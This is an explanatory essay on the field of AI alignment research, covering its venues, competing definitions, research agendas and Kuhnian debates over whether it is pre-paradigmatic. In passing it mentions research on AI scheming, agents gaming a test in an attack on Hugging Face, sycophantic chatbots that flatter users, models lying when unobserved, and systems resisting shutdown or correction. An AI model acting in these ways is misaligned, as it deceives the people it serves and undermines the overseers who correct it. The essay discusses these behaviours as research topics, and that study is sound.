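AAAI (2025), a professional society for AI researchers, announced a special track on alignment for its January 2026 conference in Singapore. The track's topics ranged from interpretability to the control of superintelligent systems. The organisers wanted academics to treat these as fundamental research questions, on the same level as traditional work on capabilities.

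Reviewers for the track had to judge whether a paper addressed a problem central to building safe AI aligned with human values, and whether its authors engaged with earlier alignment research. Under those rules, the privacy specialist's question about why a robot would resist being switched off should have counted for less, and citing alignment literature would have helped. Reviewers also had to judge whether the authors had evaluated their approach sufficiently, so a paper offering a theorem without experiments could still have had trouble. The organisers wouldn't transfer papers between this track and the main one, so authors had to decide before submitting whether to present their work as alignment.

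Two of the track's three chairs work at MIT, and one of them, Hadfield-Menell, leads an alignment group there. Vincent Conitzer directs a laboratory on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon and increasingly works on alignment. Krueger had seven doctoral students at Cambridge. He told his interviewer that he had no grand agenda for them and had looked for talented people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem.

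Groups like these give a student a supervisor, and a degree that employers will recognise even if the thesis is unusual. The quality of supervision may vary. One of Leech's critics complained in 2020 that most people doing safety research in universities had advisers with little insight into long-term alignment.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 for September 2027. His example may make it easier for other mathematicians to explain a move into AI safety to their colleagues. But the institute is recruiting people to the San Francisco Bay Area, so it could raise AI safety's standing among mathematicians while drawing some of them out of university departments.

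### The Alignment Journal

The off-switch student lacked reviewers who understood her question and a publication that a university would count. The Alignment Journal is trying to provide both. Eight senior editors decide which papers to accept. They include Hadfield-Menell, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London, and Vanessa Kosoy, who used to work with MIRI and now does mathematical alignment research at a non-profit. The seven advisers include Tsimerman, Conitzer and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. The mixture probably helps, since the professors can reassure a hiring committee and several of the others know the forum literature from the inside.

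The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers, most likely between $500 and $2,000 a paper. One version of the scheme would pay $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and add $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The founders tried a simpler scheme at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at a cost of about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to continue the discussion after the conference, perhaps because the payment didn't depend on it.

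Reviewers will be anonymous while they discuss a paper, but the journal will name them by default if it accepts the paper. One of them will write a public "reviewer abstract" explaining the paper's strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. Reviewers at most conferences are unpaid and get little public credit, so the journal's approach could make careful reviewing more attractive. The founders admit that paying reviewers could cause disputes about quality, or look to other academics like a way of pocketing charitable money.

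At first the editors invited the authors of selected papers to submit, with a plan to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

The Alignment Journal's most distinctive feature is its scope, which requires a paper to make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The off-switch theorem qualifies because it would still be true and matter if every existing model disappeared. A claim that extra training reduced a certain model's cheating from 12% to 3% on 200 programming tasks doesn't, because it is only about that model and those tasks. An author could make part of that work eligible by proving something more general, such as what a developer can and can't conclude from a test that the model can recognise.

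The editors welcome experiments that test a claim of this kind, and they also want rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. They particularly ask for negative results, such as impossibility theorems and refutations of published work. But they reject benchmark and dataset papers without review, along with evaluations that contain no theoretical or conceptual advance and interpretability papers that report findings from inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

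These rules reverse the usual advantage in machine learning, where a theorist has to explain why she has no benchmark scores. They make sense for a small journal that wants to serve people whom the conferences neglect, since a good benchmark paper can go to a conference. But some work suits neither venue. A student may have carefully described a model's strange behavior after watching it for six months, but have no high score for the conference or general claim for the journal. For now, the editors are also unlikely to review work on human-AI interaction, cognitive science or AI governance.

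Publishing in the journal can't yet help a student's career much, either. The journal plans to provide the permanent identifiers that universities expect of a publication, but these may not impress a hiring committee that has never heard of it. Authors can't publish the same work at a conference afterwards, though the journal will consider a substantially expanded version of a conference paper. A professor can risk placing a new result there to help the journal gain a reputation, but a student with only one good theorem might be wiser to send it to AAAI first.

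### Working outside universities

Many alignment researchers avoid academic publishing mainly because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel they have no time to spend writing. Non-profits can also offer something close to academic freedom, without teaching or a tenure committee.

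Researchers who skip peer review also don't always miss much, since a hundred interested readers on a forum may well catch more errors than three reluctant reviewers. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and enough overworked academics now use ChatGPT to do it that ICML added a statement to its ethics page condemning the practice.

But those readers tend to share the same assumptions. Some academic language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Many alignment researchers in the Bay Area also live with, date or take money from people in the same small circle. Transformer, itself funded mainly by the AI safety donor Coefficient Giving, has raised the concern that such a group can mistake agreement for truth.

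The group is close-knit, which makes it harder for outsiders to join. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to check a stranger from the internet. This preference may disadvantage academics who have excellent publication records but don't know anyone in the field.

A 2025 paper quoted by Transformer compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape language studies of fifty years ago. Researchers then reported that apes had learned to use signs as language, but critics later argued that many of the animals were mostly imitating or responding to their trainers. The paper warns that people who are worried about AI may likewise read too much into a model's behaviour. It notes that a small, overlapping group of authors, most of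 whom expect AGI soon, wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming. It calls for stronger evidence because it takes the risk seriously.

The authorship of those papers doesn't show that they are wrong, and people who expect a danger are often the first to look for it. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle whether AI systems scheme, because the agents seem to have been mainly trying to game their test. Sceptical reviewers from outside the field would help decide questions like this.

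A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since people don't want to spend months on a result the company won't release. A former researcher there also said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but if they are typical, academics who judge alignment by its published papers are seeing a selection partly shaped by communications and legal staff.

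## What alignment researchers disagree about

A professor reading alignment papers will find several accounts of what the field is trying to achieve. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found that researchers share a rough idea of value alignment but define it in different and often shallow ways. Some papers don't define it.

Alignment researchers disagree about what an aligned system would do, which harms matter most and which research could succeed. People who complain about disagreement in the field may mean any of these. It's hard to guess a researcher's position on one from their position on another. For example, two researchers who both fear extinction can think each other's work is useless, and a researcher who fears extinction may study the same neural network as a colleague who fears biased loan decisions.

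### What an aligned system would do

Paul Christiano defined alignment narrowly on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that an AI system is aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do", which he calls intent alignment. Under this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its owner likes them is aligned even if she prefers oranges. Better information would make the assistant more useful without making it more aligned.

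Supporters like this definition because it separates motives from competence. An assistant that means well will probably accept correction, whereas one with conflicting aims may resist it, so they think researchers should deal with motives first.

Critics question how to distinguish a misunderstanding of what someone wants from a different goal. Suppose an assistant watches a woman stay up until 3 a.m. every night, concludes that she wants to be tired, and wakes her whenever she dozes off. As far as it can tell, it is doing what she wants, so it may be aligned by Christiano's definition. Christiano has called the definition extremely imprecise, and researchers still have no reliable way to find out what a neural network is trying to do.

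Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compared six things that a system might follow, and found a problem with each.

| What the system follows | Why this may not be enough |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose. A program trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles and never finished the race |
| Intentions | People can intend something harmful, or base a plan on a mistake |
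| Preferences shown by behaviour | People choose things that hurt them, and those with few opportunities may learn to want little |
| Preferences people would have if rational and informed | A well-informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | Stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong |
| Values | People disagree about values, and somebody has to choose |

Gabriel favours values as the target, in the form of principles that can combine several of the others. For example, a system might follow a person's directions unless doing so would harm somebody else. He doesn't think anyone needs to discover the correct moral theory first. He thinks the harder task is finding a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

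Gabriel doubts that engineers can work out how to give a system values and leave others to choose the values later, because the method may suit some values better than others. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns to maximise its total reward. This suits a moral theory that tells people to maximise happiness better than one that includes rights nobody may trade away.

Common training methods have a definition of alignment built into them. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains, developers collect people's judgements about which replies are better and train the model to satisfy those preferences. The judgements then stay fixed while users and the world change.

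Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise this reliance on preferences. One of their targets is a formula that many researchers use to infer what people value from what they choose. For a choice between replies A and B, it becomes:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(value of A − value of B)))

In the formula, β measures how reliably a person picks the reply she values more. When β is zero she picks at random, and when it is large she almost always picks that reply. If β is 1 and people choose a flattering reply over an honest one 73% of the time, the formula implies that they value the flattering reply about one unit more. But they may have chosen it because they didn't notice it was wrong. The formula allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones, and a developer who treats those as preferences will train the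 model to exploit them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as being a good assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. This handles flattery better but moves much of the disagreement into the negotiation. They present their paper as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, reports that researchers still rarely examine what human values are or whose should count.

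### What counts as alignment research

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has tried to define both alignment and alignment research. The research is hard to define because one discovery can make models both safer and more capable, and people who disagree about the danger will disagree about which discoveries help. In an interview for FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety*, Ngo contrasted engineering, which aims to build powerful systems as fast as possible, with science, which aims to understand them well enough to predict how the next one will behave.

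He has also proposed two criteria for alignment research. It focuses on the worst things a model might do rather than its average performance, and it tries to explain the thinking inside the model as well as its behaviour. Finding out why a model occasionally lies when it expects nobody to check would fit both criteria much better than making a chatbot slightly more polite on average.

One reader preferred to define alignment research by its purpose, as work done mainly to make AI systems aligned. Ngo objected that nobody could then tell from a paper whether it belonged to the field. He also worried that grants and workshop places would go to people who professed the right beliefs. His own definition more easily includes an established researcher who finds neural networks fascinating but has no opinion about extinction.

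### Which harms matter most

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that researchers call alignment:

- Task reliability means that a system competently does what people want it to do.
- Social judiciousness means that a system, in the setting where people use it, doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends.
- Takeover avoidance means that a system, especially a future one more capable than people, doesn't pursue aims that are bad for them.

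Progress towards one goal can be a setback for another. If a developer makes a chatbot state fewer falsehoods as fact, the chatbot becomes more reliable, and people worried about misinformation would welcome the change. But a researcher who fears AI takeover may object that the developer has made the system more competent without making its aims safer. A system that knows more about its situation could be better at deceiving the people who supervise it.

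Most people would still want fewer hallucinations, and many who worry about takeover might too, if other safeguards came with the change. But the example shows why a newcomer can present a real improvement to alignment researchers and find that some of them think it has made things worse.

The dispute over harms also involves two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, which *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes as having different histories. Safety grew partly from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Ethics grew from research on the harm that algorithms were already doing, and has its own conferences, FAccT and AIES. The paper cites work, including a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, showing that the two communities and their methods have developed largely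 in parallel.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that presenting safety as mainly about existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. To show how much other work exists, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following the citations of 11 influential papers. After reading the results, they kept 383 and discarded those that were off topic, too narrow or without a clear safety motive.

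They sorted the dangers in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers problems such as a classifier failing on blurred photographs or wrongly labelled data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on whether an agent would let people correct it.

The review shows that many people do safety research without mentioning extinction. Some of that breadth arises because the search terms included "robust", and papers on robustness are often about noisy data. The search also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on existential risk appears. More importantly for recruitment, counting papers can't show that the emphasis on extinction drove anyone away, because the people who wrote the 383 papers evidently found a way to do the work. A student who dislikes talk of extinction may never discover that robustness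 research overlaps with alignment.

### The case for a separate field

Some people think existential risk deserves its own field because so much is at stake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, more than most other harms from AI could plausibly cause. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) calls this a popular argument for concentrating only on extreme risks, and rejects it. It argues that people are poor judges of distant catastrophes and that smaller harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, for instance if AI steadily weakens the economic structures a society depends on.

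The arithmetic also leaves out how much another researcher would help. If nobody knows how to reduce the one-in-a-thousand chance, a person might save more lives by fixing medical software that misdiagnoses patients.

A better argument is that other fields may not work on the problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) was written for AI researchers already somewhat interested in the subject, and its authors knew of no earlier technical agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Ngo makes a similar point using the example of computer security. Every programmer could in principle write secure software, but this rarely happens unless security is some team's main job. An AI system that hides its aims would also require methods that someone checking loan decisions for bias may never need.

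Safety researchers can focus on existential risk without dismissing other harms. *ARCHES* sets many of those harms aside but doesn't claim that existential safety should override everything else. Adam Gleave, who was interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought his colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics. He pointed out that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of whether anyone can align it, and that the safety and ethics communities both want independent audits.

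The dispute over harms often stems from a disagreement about what AI is. Field found that experts' answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool, and tended to think that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system and that others overstate the risks. Others saw it as an agent that would develop drives of its own. When asked whether they agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers averaged 1.29, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers' average comes from very few people (probably seven, judging by the averages), and most of the safety researchers in the survey had attended the same fellowship.

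### Three research agendas

A research agenda is a programme of work built on one view of what the alignment problem is and how people might solve it. Researchers who agree about definitions and dangers can still choose agendas that make very different assumptions.

Some alignment researchers work on the mathematical theory of agents. They describe an idealised decision-maker and prove what it would do. One example is AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power. The off-switch game is a small example of this approach. These researchers hope to learn facts that will hold however engineers build a powerful system, so they needn't wait for one to exist. The risk is that real neural networks won't resemble the agents in the proofs.

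Other researchers want weaker overseers to supervise stronger systems, which they call scalable oversight. A person who couldn't judge a long mathematical proof might ask the AI to split it into small steps, then check each one herself. She could also use another AI to help her. This approach depends on work being easier to check than to do, and on small errors not accumulating. If she judges each step correctly 99% of the time, and her errors are independent, she will judge all 200 steps of a proof correctly only about 13% of the time. Gleave warned that AI overseers also have to resist being tricked, or systems meant to supervise each other could end up hacking each other.

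Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a neural network do what, much as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a finished program. If they succeed, they could check whether a model is lying instead of relying on its answers. But the network may contain no structure that people can understand.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much they can learn about future models by studying today's, and their views on this strongly influence which agenda they prefer. A researcher who thinks a method that works on current models will probably work on their successors can experiment and correct her mistakes. One who thinks the first failure of a much more capable system might leave no chance to correct it will want an argument that the method works before anyone builds that system.

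### What researchers said they wanted

*Big Picture AI Safety* describes these differences among 17 safety experts interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked which research would reduce existential risk most, six favoured mechanistic interpretability and two opposed it. Four favoured tests of a model's outward behaviour, and another four wanted research to help governments. Of the eight who thought technical solutions would be important in preventing a disaster, four emphasised scalable oversight.

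The theory of agents had little support among the interviewees. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, and some extended the criticism to its research. Evan Hubinger defended the earlier theorists, saying that they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but by the time of the interview he too thought the best work was experimental. Nobody from MIRI, the institute most associated with this kind of theory, was available to take part, so the interviews probably understate support for it.

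Even people who favoured experiments disagreed about which ones to run. Hubinger thought only interpretability could rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra thought tests of outward behaviour could get "up to 85% of what we need" and saw no comparable progress on interpretability. They disagreed about what was likely to work before time ran out, and neither position depended on a different definition of alignment.

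The interviewer didn't ask every expert about every subject, so the counts are minimums. The interviewer also chose the experts partly for diversity of opinion, so they may disagree more than the field as a whole does. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, but two explicitly rejected the story of a misaligned AI taking control. One of them, Alex Turner, pointed out that language models usually understand what people mean, contrary to what older arguments had led him to expect.

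Bo and colleagues ran a newer and broader study, but asked about research methods rather than these agendas. They interviewed 17 people and surveyed 93, of whom 32 did technical work, 26 studied AI together with its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on ethical questions. Most agreed that the field needed more evidence about how AI affects people, but they disagreed about which studies would provide it. Technical researchers valued studies of people less and worked across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings these groups together, so researchers who never meet the other groups were probably less likely to take part.

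### One project on sycophancy

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to put his savings into a restaurant. He assumes every table will be full every night. The chatbot calls the plan exciting and offers to write the menu.

A researcher trains the chatbot to mention serious flaws. In her tests, the share of replies that ignore one falls from 40% to 10%, but users rate the new replies slightly lower. Whether she has made the chatbot better aligned depends on the definition:

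| Definition | Is the new chatbot better aligned? |
| --- | --- |
| Following instructions | Yes if the man asked for an honest opinion, but perhaps not if he asked for encouragement |
| Christiano's intent alignment | Yes if the old chatbot was seeking approval. If it had misjudged what he wanted, it has only become more competent |
| Satisfying preferences shown by behaviour | No, if users' ratings are the measure |
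| Satisfying informed preferences | Probably, since he would want to know about the flaw before spending the money |
| Serving interests | Probably, if the warning saves him from a bad investment |
| Acting on good values | Yes, if those values put honesty above politeness |
| Meeting the standards of a role | Yes for a financial adviser, but perhaps not for a character in a comedy |

A fall from 40% to 10% fits both explanations, so the researcher's numbers can't settle the verdict on intent. The verdict on preferences is the least attractive, and it helps explain why *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that following people's choices isn't enough. Those choices may be misinformed or may harm the person making them.

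The ideals that Jha and colleagues describe lead to further disagreements. Someone who wants a reliable product would call the project a success. Someone concerned with society might ask what happens when millions of people use the chatbot, and whether they will leave for a rival that flatters them more. A researcher worried about AI takeover might find advice about restaurants irrelevant, and might even worry that people will trust a frank chatbot with more important decisions before anyone knows its goals.

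Each agenda also suggests a different next step. A theorist might see this chatbot as one example of a general problem, and would want to know when a system rewarded for pleasing people has a reason to tell the truth. An oversight researcher would probably be the most enthusiastic, because people rewarded the flattery when they failed to spot the flaw. She would repeat the test on plans too complicated for the raters to judge. An interpretability researcher would check whether the old chatbot had represented the flaw internally while praising the plan, and whether training had removed the tendency to flatter or only hidden it.

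For most of the year, though, the oversight researcher and the interpretability researcher would do much the same work. They would write hundreds of flawed plans, argue about which flaws are serious, train the chatbot and read its replies. They could share data and code. Their disagreement would matter most when they chose what to test next and told other people what the result meant. The theorist has less in common with them, since she could spend the year on a proof without using a chatbot.

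### What joint statements leave open

Researchers with very different views have repeatedly signed the same documents. The Asilomar AI Principles, which Gabriel quotes, call for assurance that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems will align with human values. Someone who wants AI to follow users' intentions and someone who wants it to protect rights can both accept this principle, because it doesn't define human values or specify who decides what they are.

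In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were taking extinction seriously, which many researchers in AI ethics thought was a distraction. But the statement didn't rank extinction above every other harm, define alignment or recommend any research.

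The Singapore Consensus of 2025, written by an international group of researchers, sorts research priorities into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. Its agreement about what needs doing extends across competing countries and companies. The three areas are also broad enough to include every agenda described here. The sycophancy project could count as building a better system, and its 200 hardest test conversations as a way of assessing one.

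People can agree that a system should meet a specification but disagree about who writes it, or agree to assess risks but disagree about which to assess first. The same questions come up when a funder chooses between a theorist and an interpretability group, or when a conference chooses reviewers. Jha and colleagues propose separate pools of reviewers, and even separate conferences, for the different ideals of alignment. A newcomer's paper would then go to reviewers who share its goal, but she would have to decide which kind of alignment she was working on before submitting.

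## Whether research can advance without agreed goals

The oversight researcher and the interpretability researcher who studied the flattering chatbot could share a year's data while disagreeing about what it meant. It is less clear how far a whole field can advance with this kind of disagreement. People in alignment usually discuss this in terms borrowed from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and call their field "pre-paradigmatic".

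### Kuhn and the electricians

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, uses "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the starting point for further work. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the chapter that introduces the term, he adds that the achievement has to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and leave them plenty of problems to solve. Until a field has a paradigm, its members can't take any common belief for granted, so each writer has to rebuild the subject from its foundations and spends as much effort answering other schools as studying nature.

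Kuhn's main example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of it as important experimenters. Most of these experimenters read each other's work, but they disagreed about which effects were fundamental.

| What the school took as fundamental | What it had trouble with |
| --- | --- |
| Attraction, and producing electricity by rubbing | It treated repulsion as a mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction |
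| Attraction and repulsion equally | All but the simplest cases of conduction |
| A fluid that runs through conductors | Many cases of attraction and repulsion |

Several of the experimenters who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked won people over to his theory, even though he never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

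Electricians could now stop arguing about first principles. They had a better idea of which experiments were worth doing, and built special equipment to study a few effects in detail. They were still divided for years over Robert Symmer's 1759 proposal that electricity was two fluids rather than one. But they soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions of the theory apart, so both sides kept using it.

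Historians no longer see Franklin's ideas as a revolution in electrical theory, only as one stage in a long evolution, according to *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) describes as controversial whether any revolution has fitted Kuhn's strict description. If agreement usually arrives gradually, a newcomer who waits for alignment researchers to agree on goals may never find an obvious moment to join.

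### What the word claims about alignment

Strictly, "pre-paradigmatic" means that alignment researchers share no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. Many people use it more loosely, probably without having read Kuhn. Some may mean that nobody has defined the goal, and others that nobody can yet test a method on the very capable systems it is meant for. Still others mean only that the field is young, and hint that it will outgrow its disagreements.

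Parts of alignment research can advance without agreement on the field's goals. Several groups work on interpretability and several on scalable oversight, and within each area they share methods and use each other's results. A student who joins one of these groups doesn't have to rebuild alignment from its foundations. Disagreement over goals is a bigger obstacle for the field as a whole, since researchers in one area may doubt that another area's success would help.

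Kuhn's idea of a paradigm may also not suit a field like alignment. He observed that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum usually came with a science's first paradigm, but he made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a social need. Alignment also exists to meet a social need. Doctors can test a malaria drug without first agreeing on what health is, and alignment researchers can likewise try to stop a model from cheating. The analogy is weaker for AI systems that don't exist yet, because nobody can examine them.

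### How disagreement could keep people out

Newcomers to a field with a paradigm can use its textbooks to decide what to learn, but newcomers to alignment have to judge which agenda is most likely to succeed before they know enough to do so. A mathematician who wanted to work on the theory of agents might spend a year learning decision theory. If she wanted to join an interpretability group, she would do better to spend the year training neural networks and studying how they work internally.

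She also risks seeing her work discarded. According to Kuhn, when a field settles, people who won't accept the new paradigm lose their place in the field, and the profession ignores their work. Jean-Antoine Nollet had been the most influential electrician in continental Europe, but Franklin wrote that Nollet lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil. Something milder has already happened in alignment. The theory of agents was once central, but few of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* still supported it.

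Disagreement can also keep researchers from building on each other's work. If a hundred researchers are split evenly among ten agendas that share nothing, each group of ten has to write its own introductions and find its own reviewers, and a newcomer's result may be useful to only nine other people.

The risk that their work will be discarded probably deters professors, who have reputations to lose as Nollet did, more than students, who can take their skills elsewhere. But choosing what to learn is harder for students, who can't yet tell a promising agenda from a fashionable one. Both arguments are plausible, but they only describe what a sensible person would do, and there is little evidence that disagreement changes what people choose.

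### How disagreement could help

Franklin was a printer who took up electricity at about forty. He could make an important contribution within a few years partly because there was little established theory to master. A newcomer to alignment might likewise find a basic question that nobody has stated properly, whereas a newcomer to computer vision has to learn what thousands of people have already tried. This should appeal to established researchers in other fields, who may know a method that nobody in alignment has thought to use. But people remember Franklin because he succeeded, and many other amateurs must have had theories of electricity that failed.

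Early agreement could also commit a field to the wrong problem, much as a benchmark can narrow what researchers study. Early accounts of electricity almost never mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed to be mechanical rather than electrical. If everyone had agreed then that attraction was the only basic effect, they would have had a reason to keep ignoring repulsion. Alignment researchers could easily have made a similar mistake. Much of the early theory described agents that pursue an explicit goal, and a field that had organised all its researchers' training around such agents would have been badly prepared for chatbots.

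In defence of shared theories, Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." People who share a mistaken theory at least make precise predictions, so they can find out that they were wrong. This argument works well for research on electricity, but it works for alignment only if experiments on today's models would expose a mistaken consensus. If the mistake would show up only in a system too capable to correct, it is safer for researchers to pursue different approaches, because they are then less likely to all make the same mistake.

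### Wentworth's criticism

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, had hoped that the field would develop a paradigm and then progress much faster. In December 2024 he wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that this hope was basically dead. He thought the field had begun to settle on easy problems rather than those likely to determine whether humanity survives. He compared most safety researchers to the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

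Wentworth blames selection for much of this. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when the sensors that people rely on have been fooled. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets modest results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of those left in the field will be working on whatever produces results quickly.

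He also thinks newcomers avoid hard problems when they can't see where to start, then find a reason to work on something else. He mainly blames recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He would rather recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate, and have them form a mostly separate community. He is much more concerned about a shortage of the right established researchers than about the number of students.

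Leo Gao, another AI researcher, gave the best reply, accusing Wentworth of comparing real research with an ideal alternative. He argued that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably, and a few people do good work anyway. Gao also pointed out that critics had made the same charge against neural networks. Experts in language and vision said the networks only imitated the surface of intelligence, and many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, but this seemingly superficial work turned out to be a large part of the answer.

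Wentworth answered that he did not object to a field in which 90% of the work is poor, but to the poor work in alignment also being the most successful at attracting people. Gao replied that this had been true of machine learning too, where some of the papers that now look most important got little attention when they came out. The two were closer on interpretability, which Wentworth thought might be on track to solve the central problems if people had about ten times as much time as they seem to have.

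Gao's history shows that an expert can be wrong to call a line of work superficial, but it doesn't show that Wentworth is wrong, since many lines of work that looked superficial really were. Wentworth assumes that most alignment research is aimed at the wrong problems, and links to his arguments elsewhere. He concedes that his account of selection would also fit a field in which the easy problems were the right ones. The selection seems very likely to happen, because people on short grants face the same pressure for quick results as academics who have to publish.

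Two later reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* were also divided. One thought that much of what Wentworth criticised was sensible prioritisation of solvable problems, and said he was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The other found his account of flinching insightful, but thought people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without directly trying to solve one big problem. *What just happened?*, another critical essay, makes almost the opposite complaint to the one that the field is pre-paradigmatic. It argues that a paradigm of "pragmatic alignment" did form, and that it helped the three leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety.

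### Cryptography before and after a definition

Cryptography is a useful comparison because people practiced it for centuries before anyone defined its goal precisely. They trusted a cipher until somebody broke it. In the 1940s Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy, meaning that an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the original message from the encrypted one. But he proved that this requires a secret key at least as long as the message, which is impractical for most purposes.

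In the 1970s, cryptographers invented public-key encryption, in which anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message but only the recipient can decrypt it. Shannon's definition couldn't apply, because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could always work out the private key, and nobody had a good replacement. If a broker sends the single word "buy" or "sell", and the system always encrypts a word in the same way, an eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the published key and see which result matches the broker's message, without breaking the cipher.

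In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who had been doctoral students together at Berkeley, proposed a definition that deals with this. Whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted form, they should be able to work out almost as well without it. An equivalent version is a game:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
2. Someone tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result.
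3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

advantage = | probability of guessing correctly − 1/2 |

A system is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage shrinks towards zero very quickly as the key gets longer. The broker's system fails this test because the eavesdropper is always right, which gives an advantage of 1/2, the largest possible.

A secure public-key system therefore has to use randomness, so that the same word is encrypted differently each time. Goldwasser and Micali built one that encrypts a single 0 or 1 at a time. In a toy version, the recipient publishes the numbers 77 and 6, and keeps secret that 77 is 7 × 11. To send 0, the sender squares a random number that shares no factor with 77 and takes the remainder after dividing by 77. To send 1, the sender also multiplies the square by 6 before taking the remainder. If the random number is 3, a 0 becomes 9 and a 1 becomes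 54. If it is 5, they become 25 and 73.

The recipient divides the number received by 7. A remainder of 1, 2 or 4 means 0, and a remainder of 3, 5 or 6 means 1. Anyone can factor 77, but when the number is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to tell a 0 from a 1 without its factors. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could win the game against their system could also solve this problem, which mathematicians had long believed to be hard.

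Before the definition, a newcomer could convince others by breaking an existing cipher. If she proposed a new one, she had to wait for experts to attack it, and their failure didn't prove it was secure. With the definition, she could prove that breaking her system was as hard as solving a known problem, and strangers could check the proof. She could also improve the definition. By the early 1990s, cryptographers had published stronger versions that covered attackers who can get other messages decrypted. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that such attackers were a practical danger by exploiting the way web servers responded to altered messages.

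But cryptography attracted capable people before it had the definition. The inventors of public-key encryption worked without it, and the field's main annual conference began in 1981, a year before Goldwasser and Micali presented their paper. The definition clearly changed what researchers could prove, but its effect on how many people entered the field is much harder to establish, because the internet later created many jobs for cryptographers.

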